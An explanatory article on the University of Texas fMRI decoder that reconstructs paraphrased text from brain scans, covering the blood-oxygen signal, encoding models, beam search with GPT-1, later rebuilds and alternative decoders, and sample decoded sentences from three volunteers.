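# The University of Texas decoder that turns brain scans into sentences

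## The study, and why brain scans seemed too slow for sentences

A brain decoder is a computer program that works out what a person was hearing, seeing or thinking from a recording of their brain activity. In 2022 four researchers at the University of Texas at Austin described a decoder that produces continuous English text from brain scans, without surgery. From scans of someone listening to a story or silently telling one, it writes sentences that paraphrase the story. The researchers tested it on three volunteers. The program has to learn each brain separately, so each volunteer first listened to 16 hours of spoken stories in the scanner.

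Jerry Tang, then a doctoral student in computer science, led the study with Alexander Huth, an assistant professor of neuroscience and computer science. The other two authors were Amanda LeBel, a former research assistant in Huth's laboratory, and Shailee Jain, a graduate student, according to UT Austin's *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People’s Minds* (2023). They posted a preprint, a version not yet reviewed by a journal, on 29 September 2022. The paper, *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, came out in *Nature Neuroscience* on 1 May 2023, according to NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023). The NIH, the US government's medical research agency, paid for part of the work. Huth and Tang have filed a patent application.

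News coverage started with the preprint. In *Researchers Report Decoding Thoughts from fMRI Data*, the science journalist van Deelen described the method as apparently the first to reconstruct continuous language without going inside the skull, and quoted the remark that any cognitive neuroscientist would have laughed at the idea twenty years earlier. The doubt had a physical basis, since the scanner tracks blood, which responds slowly to brain activity.

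### What the scanner measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. When the neurons in a patch of tissue become more active, they use more oxygen, and the body sends more blood there. *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026) explains that more oxygen-rich blood arrives than the neurons need, so the amount of haemoglobin without oxygen in the patch goes down. Haemoglobin without oxygen is weakly magnetic and disturbs the scanner's signal, so the patch shows up slightly brighter when there is less of it. Researchers call this the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal.

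An fMRI scanner records changes in blood flow that follow neurons firing, not the firing itself. The signal is noisy because heartbeat and breathing also move blood.

The scanner divides the brain into voxels. *Program Comprehension Does Not Primarily Rely On the Language Centers* (2023) defines a voxel as roughly a three-dimensional pixel, covering a few cubic millimetres of tissue. Each voxel has its own signal that rises and falls over time. In the scans that Deniz, Nunez-Elizalde and colleagues, including Huth, made at the University of California, Berkeley, for *The Representation of Semantic Information Across Human Cerebral Cortex* (2019), each voxel measured 2.24 by 2.24 by 4.1 millimetres. The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, came to about 80,000 voxels in each person, and the scanner recorded a complete set every two seconds.

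fMRI provides a lot of spatial detail for a method that doesn't require opening the skull. The other common noninvasive methods are electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical signals at the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which picks up the brain's magnetic fields. Both are much faster than fMRI, with EEG following events to the millisecond, but they show less precisely where in the brain a signal began.

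### Twenty words in one image

The blood signal usually peaks six to eight seconds after neurons fire, then takes time to settle. *fMRI2GES* (2025), a paper on reconstructing gestures from scans, puts the whole fluctuation at about ten seconds and notes that a native English speaker can get through around 20 words in that time.

If a story runs at one word every half second and the scanner takes an image every two seconds, four new words go by between one image and the next. *Data-driven models and computational tools for neurolinguistics* (2020) describes an experiment with exactly these settings, in which the words appeared one at a time on a screen. Each word affects the signal for about ten seconds, so it leaves a trace in about five images in a row. Any single image therefore contains traces of about twenty words, some just beginning to show, some at their peak and some fading. Scientific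 American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model* also gives a figure of up to 20 words per image, and compares the result to a long-exposure photograph of a busy pavement, where the faces are smeared because the people kept walking.

Word order is especially hard to recover. Researchers usually assume that the brain's responses to successive words add up. If so, swapping two neighbouring words shifts each word's contribution by half a second within a ten-second response, which hardly changes the image. A decoder that had only the summed signal could not easily distinguish "the dog chased the boy" from "the boy chased the dog", because both contain the same words within the same two or three seconds.

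The scanner also takes fewer images than there are words to recover. Ten seconds of speech contains twenty unknown words but yields only five images. *fMRI2GES* calls the task ill-posed, which here means that many different answers fit the data about equally well. With a vocabulary of just a thousand words, there are 10^60 different strings of twenty. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and the Texas decoder depends on a program that can recognise likely English and throw most of the others away.

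Comparing words with images makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Each image contains measurements from tens of thousands of voxels. If different voxels respond to different kinds of words, even a blurred image carries a good deal of information about which kinds of words occurred, though much less about exactly when.

*Data-driven models and computational tools for neurolinguistics*, a review that appeared two years before the preprint, named low temporal resolution as the main disadvantage of fMRI. It prevents the scanner from registering the rapid neuronal activity involved in understanding and producing speech. That limit still applies in the Texas study, but the decoder produces text without following the rapid activity.

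### Recording from inside the skull

Researchers who wanted speed used electrodes that touch the brain, which pick up electrical activity as it happens, before bone and scalp can blur it. The common technique in the early speech work was electrocorticography, in which surgeons lay a sheet of electrodes on the surface of the brain. *Brain-to-text*, a 2015 study that decoded spoken phrases this way, says such recordings have high resolution in both space and time and a strong signal compared with the noise. It also describes earlier brain-computer interfaces, systems that turn recorded brain activity into text, speech or commands. With most of them, users steered a cursor by imagining movements or spelled out text through the brain's reactions to stimuli. These systems worked, but they were slow and not very intuitive.

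In *Reconstructing Speech from Human Auditory Cortex*, Pasley, David and colleagues (2012) used electrodes on the brains of neurosurgical patients to record activity in the auditory cortex, the region that processes sound, while the patients listened to speech. They then reconstructed the acoustic signal from those recordings. fMRI can't do this because a speech sound is over in a fraction of a second, long before the blood response that fMRI measures.

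By 2020 a group that included Joseph Makin at the University of California, San Francisco, was turning such recordings into text. Winter's *Artificial Intelligence Decodes Speech from Brain Activity* reported that the decoder covered only 30 to 50 sentences. Makin presented it as a possible basis for a speech prosthesis but cautioned that the group was "not there yet". The four participants all had a history of epileptic seizures and already had electrodes in their brains.

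Implanting electrodes requires opening the skull, which carries real medical risk, so for years scientists mostly worked with patients who needed the operation anyway. They could not recruit healthy volunteers, and they had limited say over where the electrodes went or how long they stayed. A person who has lost the ability to speak might reasonably accept the risk, but many others would not. According to the NIH's summary, the case for a non-invasive system, which records from outside the skull, is that far more people could use it.

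The trade-off remains. Implants have improved a great deal, and *Brain Implant Lets Man With Severe Paralysis Speak in His Own Voice* (Cassella, 2026) describes a man who can hardly move but talks through one. But the operation still puts people off, and *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* (Dolan, 2026) called it "risky neurosurgery" in November 2026.

### Choosing from a list

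Decoding from outside the skull was much further behind in 2022, but the size of the gap is easy to miss because "decoding" refers to several different achievements. *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, a 2026 survey of the field by Yang, Duan and colleagues, separates them by output. A system may pick the right item from a set of candidates, transcribe the exact words, or reconstruct the meaning. All three can put text on a screen, but they need different tests, and a high score on one does not imply a high score on another.

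Nearly all the earlier fMRI work involved picking from a set of candidates. *MapGuide* (2024), which presents a later fMRI decoder, traces this work back to a 2008 study by Tom Mitchell and colleagues, in which a program had to decide which of two words went with a given brain image. Guessing would be right half the time, so a score reliably above half shows that the image contains information about the word. That was important to show, but the test gives the decoder the correct answer along with one wrong one, and nobody supplies the correct answer outside the laboratory. The test is also fairly easy, since a program can choose between "celery" and "aeroplane" by detecting only something vaguely food-like.

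Ten years later Francisco Pereira and colleagues extended the approach to sentences. They represented each sentence's meaning as a list of numbers, and they too scored the decoder on pairs. To deal with the slow blood response, they left a gap between sentences. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), which reanalysed the recordings, reports that the scanner took one image in each gap, and that the researchers ran every experiment three times and averaged the results to reduce noise. The design is sensible and avoids much of the overlap between sentences, but ordinary speech doesn't have such pauses or repetitions.

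Even a small choice can matter to a patient. In 2010, according to Scientific American, scientists used fMRI to ask yes-or-no questions of a man who could not control his body and seemed unconscious. But each answer only chooses between two options, and the person asking has to think of the right question first.

Faster recordings did not solve the problem either. *Decoding speech perception from non-invasive brain recordings*, a study from the same period as the Texas work, reported up to 80% accuracy in its best participants, and its decoder could handle words and phrases that were not in its training data. But the task was still to match a recording to the right stretch of speech among many candidates. Huth was therefore fair in telling the university's press office that earlier non-invasive work had typically produced "single words or short sentences". In November 2025, d'Ascoli, Bel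 and colleagues wrote in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* that deep learning had made it possible to decode language from recordings made inside the skull, but that doing so from outside was still an open challenge.

### The maps of meaning

The Texas decoder grew out of research with a different purpose, which was to find where the brain represents the meanings of words. Huth worked on this in Jack Gallant's laboratory at Berkeley before he moved to Austin. In 2016 Huth, Gallant and colleagues published *Natural speech reveals the semantic maps that tile human cerebral cortex*. Seven people listened to hours of stories in the scanner, and the researchers worked out which kinds of words raised the signal in each voxel of each person's cortex.

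To do this they needed to turn meaning into numbers. Deniz and colleagues, who used the same method in 2019, describe how it works. Researchers take 985 basic English words and count how often any word of interest appears within 15 words of each one in a huge body of text (popular books, millions of Wikipedia pages and tens of millions of Reddit comments). After some rescaling, every word has a list of 985 numbers that describes which words it tends to appear near. "Doctor" and "nurse" tend to appear near similar words, so their lists are alike, while the lists for "doctor" and "gravel" are not.

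The next step is an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from the words a person hears. The model treats the signal in a voxel as a weighted sum of the word numbers from the recent past. Deniz and colleagues allowed for the slowness of blood by including ten delays, from 0 to 18 seconds:

signal(t) = w₀·x(t) + w₂·x(t−2) + … + w₁₈·x(t−18) + noise

Here x(t) is the list of 985 numbers for the words spoken around time t, and each w is a matching list of weights. Fitting the model means finding the weights that best reproduce the recorded signal. For example, large weights on the numbers associated with family words mean that the voxel responds when the story is about family.

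Each voxel needs 9,850 weights, one for each of the 985 numbers at each of the ten delays, but two hours of listening at one image every two seconds gives only about 3,600 images. An ordinary fit would be meaningless with more unknowns than observations, so the researchers used a form of ridge regression, which penalises large weights to prevent the model from fitting noise. They then checked the result on a story they had not used for fitting.

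The 2016 maps showed meaning spread across much of the cortex, in intricate patterns that seemed consistent across people. Most areas of this network, which researchers call the semantic system, responded to groups of related concepts, and no voxel stood for a single word.

A commentator in Discover thought the method was not yet mind reading, for a reason that still applies. It might be able to tell whether a person was thinking about "child" or "yellow", because the two belong to very different categories, but separating "blue" from "yellow", or "son" from "daughter", would be much harder. On this view, a scan could reveal the kind of thought a person was having but not the thought itself. This seems right, because if a voxel responds to a whole family of related words, its signal cannot single out one of them.

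Combining many voxels that respond most strongly to different meanings can narrow down the possibilities further, though similar meanings will always be the hardest to tell apart.

In the 2019 study, Deniz and colleagues tested whether the maps are specific to hearing. Nine people, Huth among them, listened to and read the same stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*, a programme on which people tell true stories from their own lives. When they read, the words appeared one at a time in the centre of a screen, each for exactly as long as the speaker had taken to say it. The researchers acknowledge that this is an odd way to read, but it kept the timing identical, so only the sense organ differed. They fitted one encoding model to each person's listening data and another to the reading data, with extra terms to account for the effects of sounds, letters and movement on the screen.

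The two sets of maps were almost identical. A model fitted to a person's responses during listening predicted the same person's responses during reading, and vice versa, across large parts of the temporal, parietal and prefrontal cortex on both sides of the brain. The predictions failed in the sensory regions, where responses to sound and print would be expected to differ. A later experiment, *Convergence of Modality Invariance and Attention Selectivity in the Cortical Semantic Circuit*, found the same kind of overlap between heard and written language in models built on meaning, but no such prominent overlap in models built on speech sounds.

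The predictions were imprecise. Averaged over the nine people, the correlation between predicted and actual signal at the best-predicted spot in the cortex was 0.27 for listening and 0.28 for reading, where 1 would be perfect. This means the predictions explained less than a tenth of the variation in the signal there. Averaging across differently shaped brains lowers the correlation, and individual maps did better. But a single voxel is still weak evidence about what somebody heard, so a decoder would need to pool thousands of them.

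Given the timing problem, these findings make meaning look like a much better target than sound. The sounds in a sentence change many times a second and blur together in the blood signal, but the subject changes more slowly. A speaker describing a car accident will probably still be describing it ten seconds later, so an image that mixes twenty words mixes words on much the same subject. A wide stretch of cortex also responds to meaning, which gives the decoder more voxels to work with. The 2019 study didn't test whether the maps hold for a story a person tells silently, with no sound for the auditory cortex to process, but there was some reason to hope they would, since they hold for print as well as speech.

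A decoder that aims for meaning can't reliably recover the exact wording. Two sentences that mean nearly the same thing should produce nearly the same brain image, so the decoder has little basis for choosing between them.

The older word numbers also ignored context, so "bank" got the same 985 values whether it meant a riverbank or a place to keep money. Huth told Physics World that the key to the decoder's success was bigger and better training datasets, along with a neural-network language model that replaced these hand-built features. The training data came from 16 hours of stories per volunteer, several times what the 2019 study had used.

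## How the decoder turns a scan into text

The Texas decoder generates candidate wordings, predicts the brain scan each one would have caused, and keeps the wordings whose predicted scans come closest to the real one. The predictions come from an encoding model fitted to one person's brain. The candidate wordings come from a language model, a program that estimates which words are likely to come next in a text and has no access to the scan.

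### Fitting the encoding model

The researchers built the encoding model from the 16 hours of listening. Huth's *Reporting Summary* (2023), the methods form that accompanies the paper, lists 16 scanning sessions per volunteer. The researchers used the first session to image the anatomy and locate regions such as the auditory cortex. In each later session, the volunteer heard five or six stories from *The Moth Radio Hour* or *Modern Love* while wearing a custom-fitted head case to keep the head still. To find the time of every word, the researchers used software to align each story's audio with its transcript, then checked the result by hand. *MapGuide*, which used the same data, lists 27,449 training images.

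The Texas group then turned the words into numbers using GPT-1, an early relative of the model behind ChatGPT, instead of the 985 hand-built features. Sato and Kobayashi (2025) rebuilt the decoder from the public data and describe the steps in detail in *Decoding Semantic Representations in the Brain Under Language Stimuli*. GPT-1 passes a text through 12 layers, and each layer represents a word as 768 numbers that also depend on the words before it, so "bank" can now have more than one set of numbers. The decoder gives GPT-1 each word along with the five words before it, then uses the numbers from the ninth layer.

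Words come at irregular times and the scanner takes an image every two seconds, so a filter first converts the word numbers into one list per image. The encoding model then predicts the signal in a voxel from the lists for the preceding eight seconds:

r̂(t) = w₂·x(t−2) + w₄·x(t−4) + w₆·x(t−6) + w₈·x(t−8)

This is the same kind of weighted sum as in the earlier encoding models. r̂(t) is the predicted signal in one voxel at time t, in seconds. Each x is now the list of 768 numbers for the words the person heard around the time in brackets, and each w is that voxel's list of 768 weights for one delay. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results.

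To find the weights, the researchers again used ridge regression, which looks for the weights that make this total as small as possible:

Σ [r(t) − r̂(t)]² + α × (sum of all the squared weights)

The first part adds up the squared differences between the recorded signal r(t) and the predicted signal r̂(t) over all the images. The second part, the regularisation, penalises large weights, and α sets how strong the penalty is.

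Each voxel needs 3,072 weights, and there are about 27,000 images to fit them to, roughly nine per weight. Two hours of listening would give only about 3,600 images, barely more than one per weight. The better ratio is probably a large part of why the extra hours in the scanner helped, although neighbouring images overlap so much that they contain less information than 27,000 independent images would.

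The decoder uses only the 10,000 voxels that the model predicts best in a person's training data. Even these are hard to predict. *The Capacity of Thought* (Suvakovic, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the same system and then enlarged the selection to 15,000 voxels. In one volunteer, the correlation between prediction and recording averaged 0.34 across the best hundred voxels, so the model explained about an eighth of their variation.

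Because the predictions are this rough, the decoder also needs an estimate of how they tend to be wrong. Antonello, Tang and colleagues describe the mathematics in *How Many Bytes Can You Take Out Of Brain-To-Text Decoding?* (2024), a later paper from the Texas laboratory. They assume that the errors follow a bell curve, and they estimate its shape from stories left out of the fitting. They also estimate which voxels tend to be wrong together. A heartbeat can push thousands of voxels in the same direction at once, and a program that treated each voxel as separate evidence would count one disturbance thousands of times.

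### Counting the words

A separate, simpler model estimates how many words the person heard. It is another linear regression, but it works in the other direction, from the scan to a word count, and uses only voxels in the auditory cortex. For each two-second interval, it estimates the count from the images taken over the following eight seconds. If the estimate is four, the decoder places four words in that interval, half a second apart.

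To find the auditory cortex, the researchers played each volunteer a one-minute clip ten times. The clip had 20 seconds each of music by Arcade Fire, speech by the radio presenter Ira Glass, and natural sounds such as a babbling brook.

In Sato and Kobayashi's rebuild, the estimated word counts correlated at 0.74 with the true counts on a story the model had not seen. That is much better than the encoding model does in a typical voxel, presumably because the auditory cortex responds strongly to speech and much less to a pause. The count doesn't show which words were spoken. If it is too low, the decoder has to cover the same stretch of story in fewer words, so it could not match the original word for word even if it captured the meaning perfectly.

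Counting words is convenient in English because its spelling separates them with spaces. *Decoding Continuous Character-based Language from Non-invasive Brain Recordings* (2024) adapts the method to Chinese and estimates the number of characters rather than words.

### Searching for a matching text

There are far too many possible texts for the program to predict a scan for each one and pick the best match, so the Texas group used a beam search.

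A beam search builds the text one word at a time and keeps a fixed number of the best partial texts, called the beam. Sato and Kobayashi's version keeps five, each beginning with a pronoun such as "I" or "She". When the word-count model indicates another word, GPT-1 lists likely continuations for every text in the beam. The encoding model predicts the scan that each extended text would cause, and the program keeps the five texts whose predictions best match the recorded scan.

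The decoder has to keep several candidate texts because the images that help it judge a word come later. The encoding model assumes that a word affects the images from two to eight seconds after the person hears it, and by then the person has heard another dozen words. A wrong word may look slightly better than the right one at first. Later images can bring the right one back to the top, but only if it is still in the beam, because the search never returns to texts it has dropped.

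The decoder considers only words that are likely according to GPT-1. Sato and Kobayashi kept the most probable words until their probabilities added up to 90%, and left out any word less than a tenth as probable as the top one. The Texas group had further trained GPT-1 on Reddit comments and on 240 autobiographical stories from the two programmes, none of which the volunteers heard. Its suggestions therefore tend to resemble people telling stories about their own lives, which is also what the volunteers were listening to.

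### Bayes' rule, with an example

The logic behind the search is Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

p(words | scan) ∝ p(scan | words) × p(words)

The left side is the probability that the person heard certain words, given the scan, and ∝ means "is proportional to". p(scan | words) is the probability of recording this scan if the person had heard those words, and it comes from the encoding model and its error estimates. p(words), called the prior, is the probability of the words before anyone looks at the scan, and it comes from the language model.

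An invented example with three voxels shows how the terms combine. A woman in the scanner hears someone say "I had no wallet", and the decoder has already produced "I had no". The language model proposes "wallet" and "idea" as the next word. "Idea" is the more common continuation, so its prior is 0.6 and that of "wallet" is 0.4. The recorded signals are (1.0, 0.2, −0.5). The encoding model predicts (0.8, 0.1, −0.4) for "wallet" and (0.1, 0.9, 0.3) for "idea".

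The squared errors are:

A: 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.06

B: 0.9² + 0.7² + 0.8² = 1.94

If the noise in each voxel is independent and has a variance of 1, the probability of the scan is proportional to e raised to the power of minus half the squared error. That gives 0.970 for "wallet" and 0.379 for "idea", so the scan is about 2.6 times as likely if the word is "wallet". Multiplying by the priors gives 0.388 and 0.227. "Wallet", which the language model had rated less likely than "idea", is now narrowly ahead, with a probability of 0.388 / (0.388 + 0.227), or about 0.63.

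More voxels can make the evidence very strong. Ten such groups of three voxels, with independent noise, would favour "wallet" by about 12,000 to 1. If all ten groups had the same noise, the real odds would still be only 2.6 to 1, which is why the Texas group estimated which voxels tend to share noise.

The decoder departs from the formula in two ways. Its beam search examines only a tiny share of the possible texts, so it may miss the best one. It also uses the prior more crudely than the formula prescribes. As Antonello and colleagues describe it, the language model proposes the candidates and the encoding model ranks them by p(scan | words). A word's probability under the language model therefore affects whether it is considered, but not how it is ranked.

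In the example, the full rule and the Texas procedure both choose "wallet". But if the priors were 0.2 for "wallet" and 0.8 for "idea", the full rule would choose "idea", with a probability of about 0.61, while the Texas procedure would still choose "wallet". With priors of 0.05 and 0.8, "wallet" would fall below Sato and Kobayashi's cut-off of one tenth, and the encoding model would never evaluate it, however well it matched the scan. Such a cut-off would tend to exclude unexpected words, including most names. According to Scientific American, the decoder can't decipher proper nouns.

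A decoder can also give the prior an explicit weight. Maghsoudi, Kankanala and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG*, did this with magnetic recordings of people hearing or imagining two short poems. Their brain decoder draws up the shortlist, and the program then ranks the words by a combined score:

score = (1 − α) × brain score + α × language-model score

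(This α is unrelated to the regression penalty.) Accuracy was highest at an intermediate value of α. The best value was higher for imagined speech, where the brain signal was weaker. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, which gives the prior more influence when the evidence is weak. The experiment differs greatly from decoding a new story, because the vocabulary came from the two poems and the program was given the start and end of each word. Still, it suggests that one fixed balance between scan and language model won't suit every task.

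### Why the output is a paraphrase

In the example, the language model could also suggest a third candidate, "purse", after "I had no". GPT-1 gives "purse" and "wallet" similar numbers, so the encoding model predicts nearly the same scan for both, say (0.79, 0.12, −0.41) for "purse". The squared error is 0.0586 for "purse" and 0.06 for "wallet". The wrong word fits very slightly better, so the decoder writes "purse".

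Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, published the decoded text beside the words the volunteers had heard. In one story, the speaker says "i was crying i had no wallet", and one volunteer's decoder produced "i was crying i didn't have my purse". The construction and noun differ, but the situation is the same. This is a favourable example, because the decoders for the other two volunteers produced nothing about crying or a missing wallet for the same ten seconds.

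The blur in the scan adds to the problem by making word order hard to recover. In *Decoder generates language from non-invasive brain scans* (Freeman, 2023), Huth explains that "we always see words mashed together".

Antonello and colleagues measured how much a single image narrows down the text. They scored the true passage against more than 140,000 others and counted how many of the others seemed to match the scan better. With the GPT-1 encoding model and one volunteer, an image supplied about 11 bits of information on average, enough to pick one passage out of about 2,000 equally likely ones. Suvakovic and colleagues' rebuild has a vocabulary of 4,668 words, and identifying four words drawn from it at random would take about 49 bits. This comparison is rough because real English is much more predictable than random words, successive images share information, and Antonello and colleagues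 consider their estimates lower bounds. But the image still leaves much of the text undetermined, and the language model fills the gap with likely English.

Better predictions would narrow the gap. When Llama-2, a much larger language model, supplied the word numbers, the figure rose to about 14 bits. Antonello and colleagues then replaced the predictions with near-ideal ones, the average of a volunteer's own responses to nine other hearings of the same story. This added 2.7 bits on average, and an ideal estimate of the noise added another 1.2. So the Texas decoder leaves some information in the scan unused, though probably not enough to yield a transcript.

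### How much of the text comes from the language model

The decoder produces fluent text whether or not the scan is useful, so a reader can't tell from the text alone when it has stopped reflecting the scan. When the match is poor, GPT-1 continues the story it has already begun, and each new word makes more words on the same subject likely. In one passage, the speaker is walking through a quiet neighbourhood at night, listening to the sprinklers. By then, the decoder for one volunteer was producing text about a character in a book who "plays guitar and video games for hours at a time".

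A fair test therefore has to compare the decoder with the language model alone, so the Texas laboratory also generates texts from GPT-1 without any brain data and scores them in the same way. Sato and Kobayashi did the same for four language models. The two largest, Llama 3 and OPT, predicted brain activity better than either version of GPT-1. But the version of GPT-1 with extra training on stories decoded best on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. Its text was significantly closer to the real story than chance at 94% of time points, compared with 28 to 44% for the other three models.

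But GPT-1 with the extra training also scored higher without any scan than the other three scored with one. It had learned to write like speakers on *The Moth*, and its small vocabulary closely matched theirs. All four decoders scored between 58 and 82% on a different measure, which uses an OpenAI model to compare whole passages. Sato and Kobayashi conclude that the kind of text a language model tends to write matters more for decoding than how well it predicts brain activity. This seems right for stories like these, and it suggests that the decoder would do worse with other kinds of speech, such as a technical lecture, until someone retrained the language model.

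A newer language model doesn't help much by itself. Suvakovic and colleagues still used GPT-1 to turn words into numbers, but had GPT-2, its larger successor, propose the words. With this change and the extra voxels, the average METEOR score over three stories rose from 0.134 to 0.144. METEOR measures word overlap and gives some credit for synonyms. Their main reported gain of 11% comes from choosing the better set-up for each story after seeing the scores. With one set-up throughout, the gain is about 7%.

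Changing the search helped more. Antonello and colleagues fitted up to 50 versions of the encoding model, leaving a different story out of the training data each time, and decoded the same scan with each version. They then used a second beam search to look for a text as close as possible in meaning to all the results. A single run can produce an odd storyline, but 50 runs are unlikely to all produce the same one, so what they have in common is more likely to come from the scan.

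The researchers measured BERTScore in standard deviations above texts that GPT-1 wrote with no scan:

| Word numbers from | Runs combined | Average score, three volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 1 | 16.0 |
| Llama-2 | 1 | 17.5 |
| GPT-1 | 20 | 19.6 |
| Llama-2 | 50 | 23.0 |

GPT-1 generated the candidate words in every case. Combining 20 runs that used the old encoding model improved the results more than switching to an encoding model based on a language model about a hundred times larger. Antonello and colleagues take this as a sign that the prior built into the beam search may not suit the problem, and that improving the prior could help more than improving predictions of the scan. Their best version is far too slow to use, because it needs about 500 hours on an A100, a powerful graphics processor, to decode a 15-minute scan.

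### Going straight from scan to text

An alternative is to train a network on pairs of scans and texts to turn scans directly into text. This avoids predicting a scan for every candidate, and the network can learn relationships that a weighted sum can't express. But training data is scarce. Sixteen hours of stories is a lot of time in a scanner but very little text by the standards of language models, so most of these systems take a language model that has already been trained and try to feed the scan into it.

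*MapGuide* uses a network to convert the scan into the kind of numbers that GPT-1 uses for text, then a beam search to find words whose numbers match. It still compares each candidate with the recording, but as descriptions of text instead of as scans. The test used the same three volunteers, GPT-1 model and search settings as the Texas study, so it isolates fairly well the effect of converting scans into text features instead of text into predicted scans. On BLEU, which measures how many of the decoded words also appear in the true text, the average margin over chance was 77% larger than with the Texas method. Much of that average gain came from one volunteer, for whom the margin more than doubled. For the other two it grew by about half, and for one of them the word error rate hardly changed.

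The same paper reports that the Texas method performed worse when a more complex, non-linear network replaced its linear encoding model, although non-linear networks worked better for going from scan to text. The simple regression in the original study was therefore a sensible choice for that method.

*BrainLLM* (Ye, Ai and colleagues, 2023) drops the list of candidates. A small network turns the scan into vectors of the same size as those that Llama-2 uses for words. Llama-2 receives these vectors along with the preceding text and continues the text. The researchers trained only the small network and left Llama-2 unchanged. As a control, they gave the system scans from the wrong moments. On the Texas data, Llama-2 rated the true continuation as more likely with the correct scan than with a wrong one in about 79% of comparisons. The advantage was smaller when people judged pairs of outputs.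 They preferred the text from the correct scan 48% of the time and the text from a wrong scan 39% of the time, and could not decide on the rest.

So the scan does contribute something, especially where the language model alone would predict the next words poorly. In the main test, the system's BLEU score was at least 40% higher than the Texas method's, but the system received the true preceding words, which nobody would have in practice. When the researchers withheld those words and had each system reconstruct a whole ten-minute story, the two performed about equally well.

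A direct decoder can score well without using the scan, as Suvakovic and colleagues found when they built one around a small Llama 3.2 model. It picked the correct next word from 100 options 43% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. When the researchers replaced every scan with zeros, accuracy stayed at about 43%, because the decoder was relying on the preceding words. Hiding half of those words during training had not prevented this. The project was modest and had limited computing power, and it doesn't refute other direct decoders, some of which pass similar checks.

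A decoder that turns scans directly into text can learn to ignore the scan and still score well. The Texas method is less prone to this failure because it uses the scan to make the final choice between candidates. If the scan were blank, that choice would be close to arbitrary, and the text would soon be about something else.

This makes some later results hard to judge. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) repeats the BrainLLM approach with newer Llama models and reports BERTScores of 0.81 to 0.83 as evidence that the decoded text preserves the meaning, though BLEU was only 0.07 to 0.12. Suvakovic and colleagues' direct decoder reached a BERTScore of 0.89 on single words, even though the scan did not improve its score. The two tests differ, but a raw BERTScore above 0.8 is weak evidence unless the same system scores lower without the scan.

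Other groups have used language models to decode scans in different ways. Yin, Ye and Li (2024), in *Language Reconstruction with Brain Predictive Coding from fMRI Data*, train a network to produce text from the scan, aided by signals that may reflect the words a listener expects next. Liu and Kobayashi (2026), in *MindAlign*, decode inner speech by extracting a rough sketch of the meaning from the scan, then using it with visual context to prompt an unchanged language model. The first step has to be fitted to each person, but the second carries over from one person to another. They report that the scan affects the content beyond what the visual context alone would suggest. Because this method also starts from a sketch of the meaning, there is no reason to expect exact wording from it.

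Some recent work avoids the problem of fluent text by choosing from existing passages. In *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025), Jalouzot, Thual and colleagues trained networks to predict text features from a scan and then find the matching passage among about 2,000. For the three volunteers with the most data, the right passage was in the top ten 27% of the time, compared with 0.5% by chance. Volunteers with about four hours of training data averaged only 6%, and accuracy was still rising at 13.5 hours, so direct decoders evidently need long scanning sessions too.

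Caris, Jalouzot and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Naturalistic Speech from fMRI with Temporal Modeling and Multimodal Alignment*, raised the figure to almost 44% on the Texas recordings. Their network, NOEMA, takes seven consecutive images and uses their order. In a second set of recordings, of French speakers listening to podcasts, one image gave 29% and seven gave 43%, so changes in the blood signal over time contain information that a single image lacks.

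When NOEMA matched scans from the French recordings to text features alone, it put the right passage in the top ten 28% of the time. Features of the audio raised this to 36%, and features from a speech-recognition program raised it to 43%. The scans evidently hold a good deal of information about how the speech sounded. The Texas decoder uses sound only to count the words, and chooses the words themselves from meaning.

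## What the three volunteers' scans showed

The main test used a story that was not in the training data, *Where There's Smoke*, which Jenifer Hixson told in about ten minutes on *The Moth Radio Hour*. In it, a young woman jumps out of her boyfriend's car during a fight, meets another woman crying in the street, and shares cigarettes with her. Each volunteer listened to the story in the scanner. The decoder used scans from a single hearing, without the averaging over repeats that had helped earlier sentence decoders. Tang and colleagues published the decoded text for all three volunteers, whom they call S1, S2 and S3, beside the original, so readers can see both the failures and the successes.

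The study's best-known line comes five minutes into the story, when the narrator says "i don't have my driver's license yet". The decoder for S3 produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet", which keeps the main fact but none of the words that express it. It also changes "I" to "she", and the surrounding decoded text mixes up who did what. In the story, the narrator has just jumped out of a car and can't drive, so her new friend offers her a ride. In the decoded version, the narrator has the car, pushes the other woman out of it and then decides to take her home. The decoder still kept a woman who can't drive, a sudden exit from a car and a journey home.

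Scientific American lists pronouns among the decoder's weak points. The decoder mixes up "I" and "she", as well as "wallet" and "purse", probably because the words in each pair appear in similar kinds of sentences.

The other two decoders also recovered some of the story at that moment, as the first row of this table shows. The last row comes from a stretch where none of the three did.

| Heard | S1 | S2 | S3 |
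|---|---|---|---|
| "i don't have my driver's license yet" | "i had to get my license to drive" | "i decided to call a friend and ask him to drive" | "she has not even started to learn to drive yet" |
| "she has her hands in her face oh she's crying" | "she looked scared and the guy just kept staring at me" | "then up at me she started crying" | "i walked in to see her crying" |
| "says you got a cigarette" | "asked if i wanted a beer" | "asked if we had any money" | "i asked her if she had any money" |
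| "in the crook of his arm a little boy sleeping" | "the skin on the side of my face" | "my face was pressed against a tree trunk" | "she was pushing my hand down into the water" |

In the third row, one stranger still asks another for something, but it is beer or money instead of a cigarette. Cigarettes come up throughout the story, yet the word "cigarette" appears in none of the three decoded texts. When the narrator looks back at the end on what smoking meant to her, the text for S1 is about drinking and the text for S3 is about alcoholism and drugs. Numbers are missing too. The text for S1 describes one apartment as "about feet long", probably because the decoder's vocabulary has no numerals.

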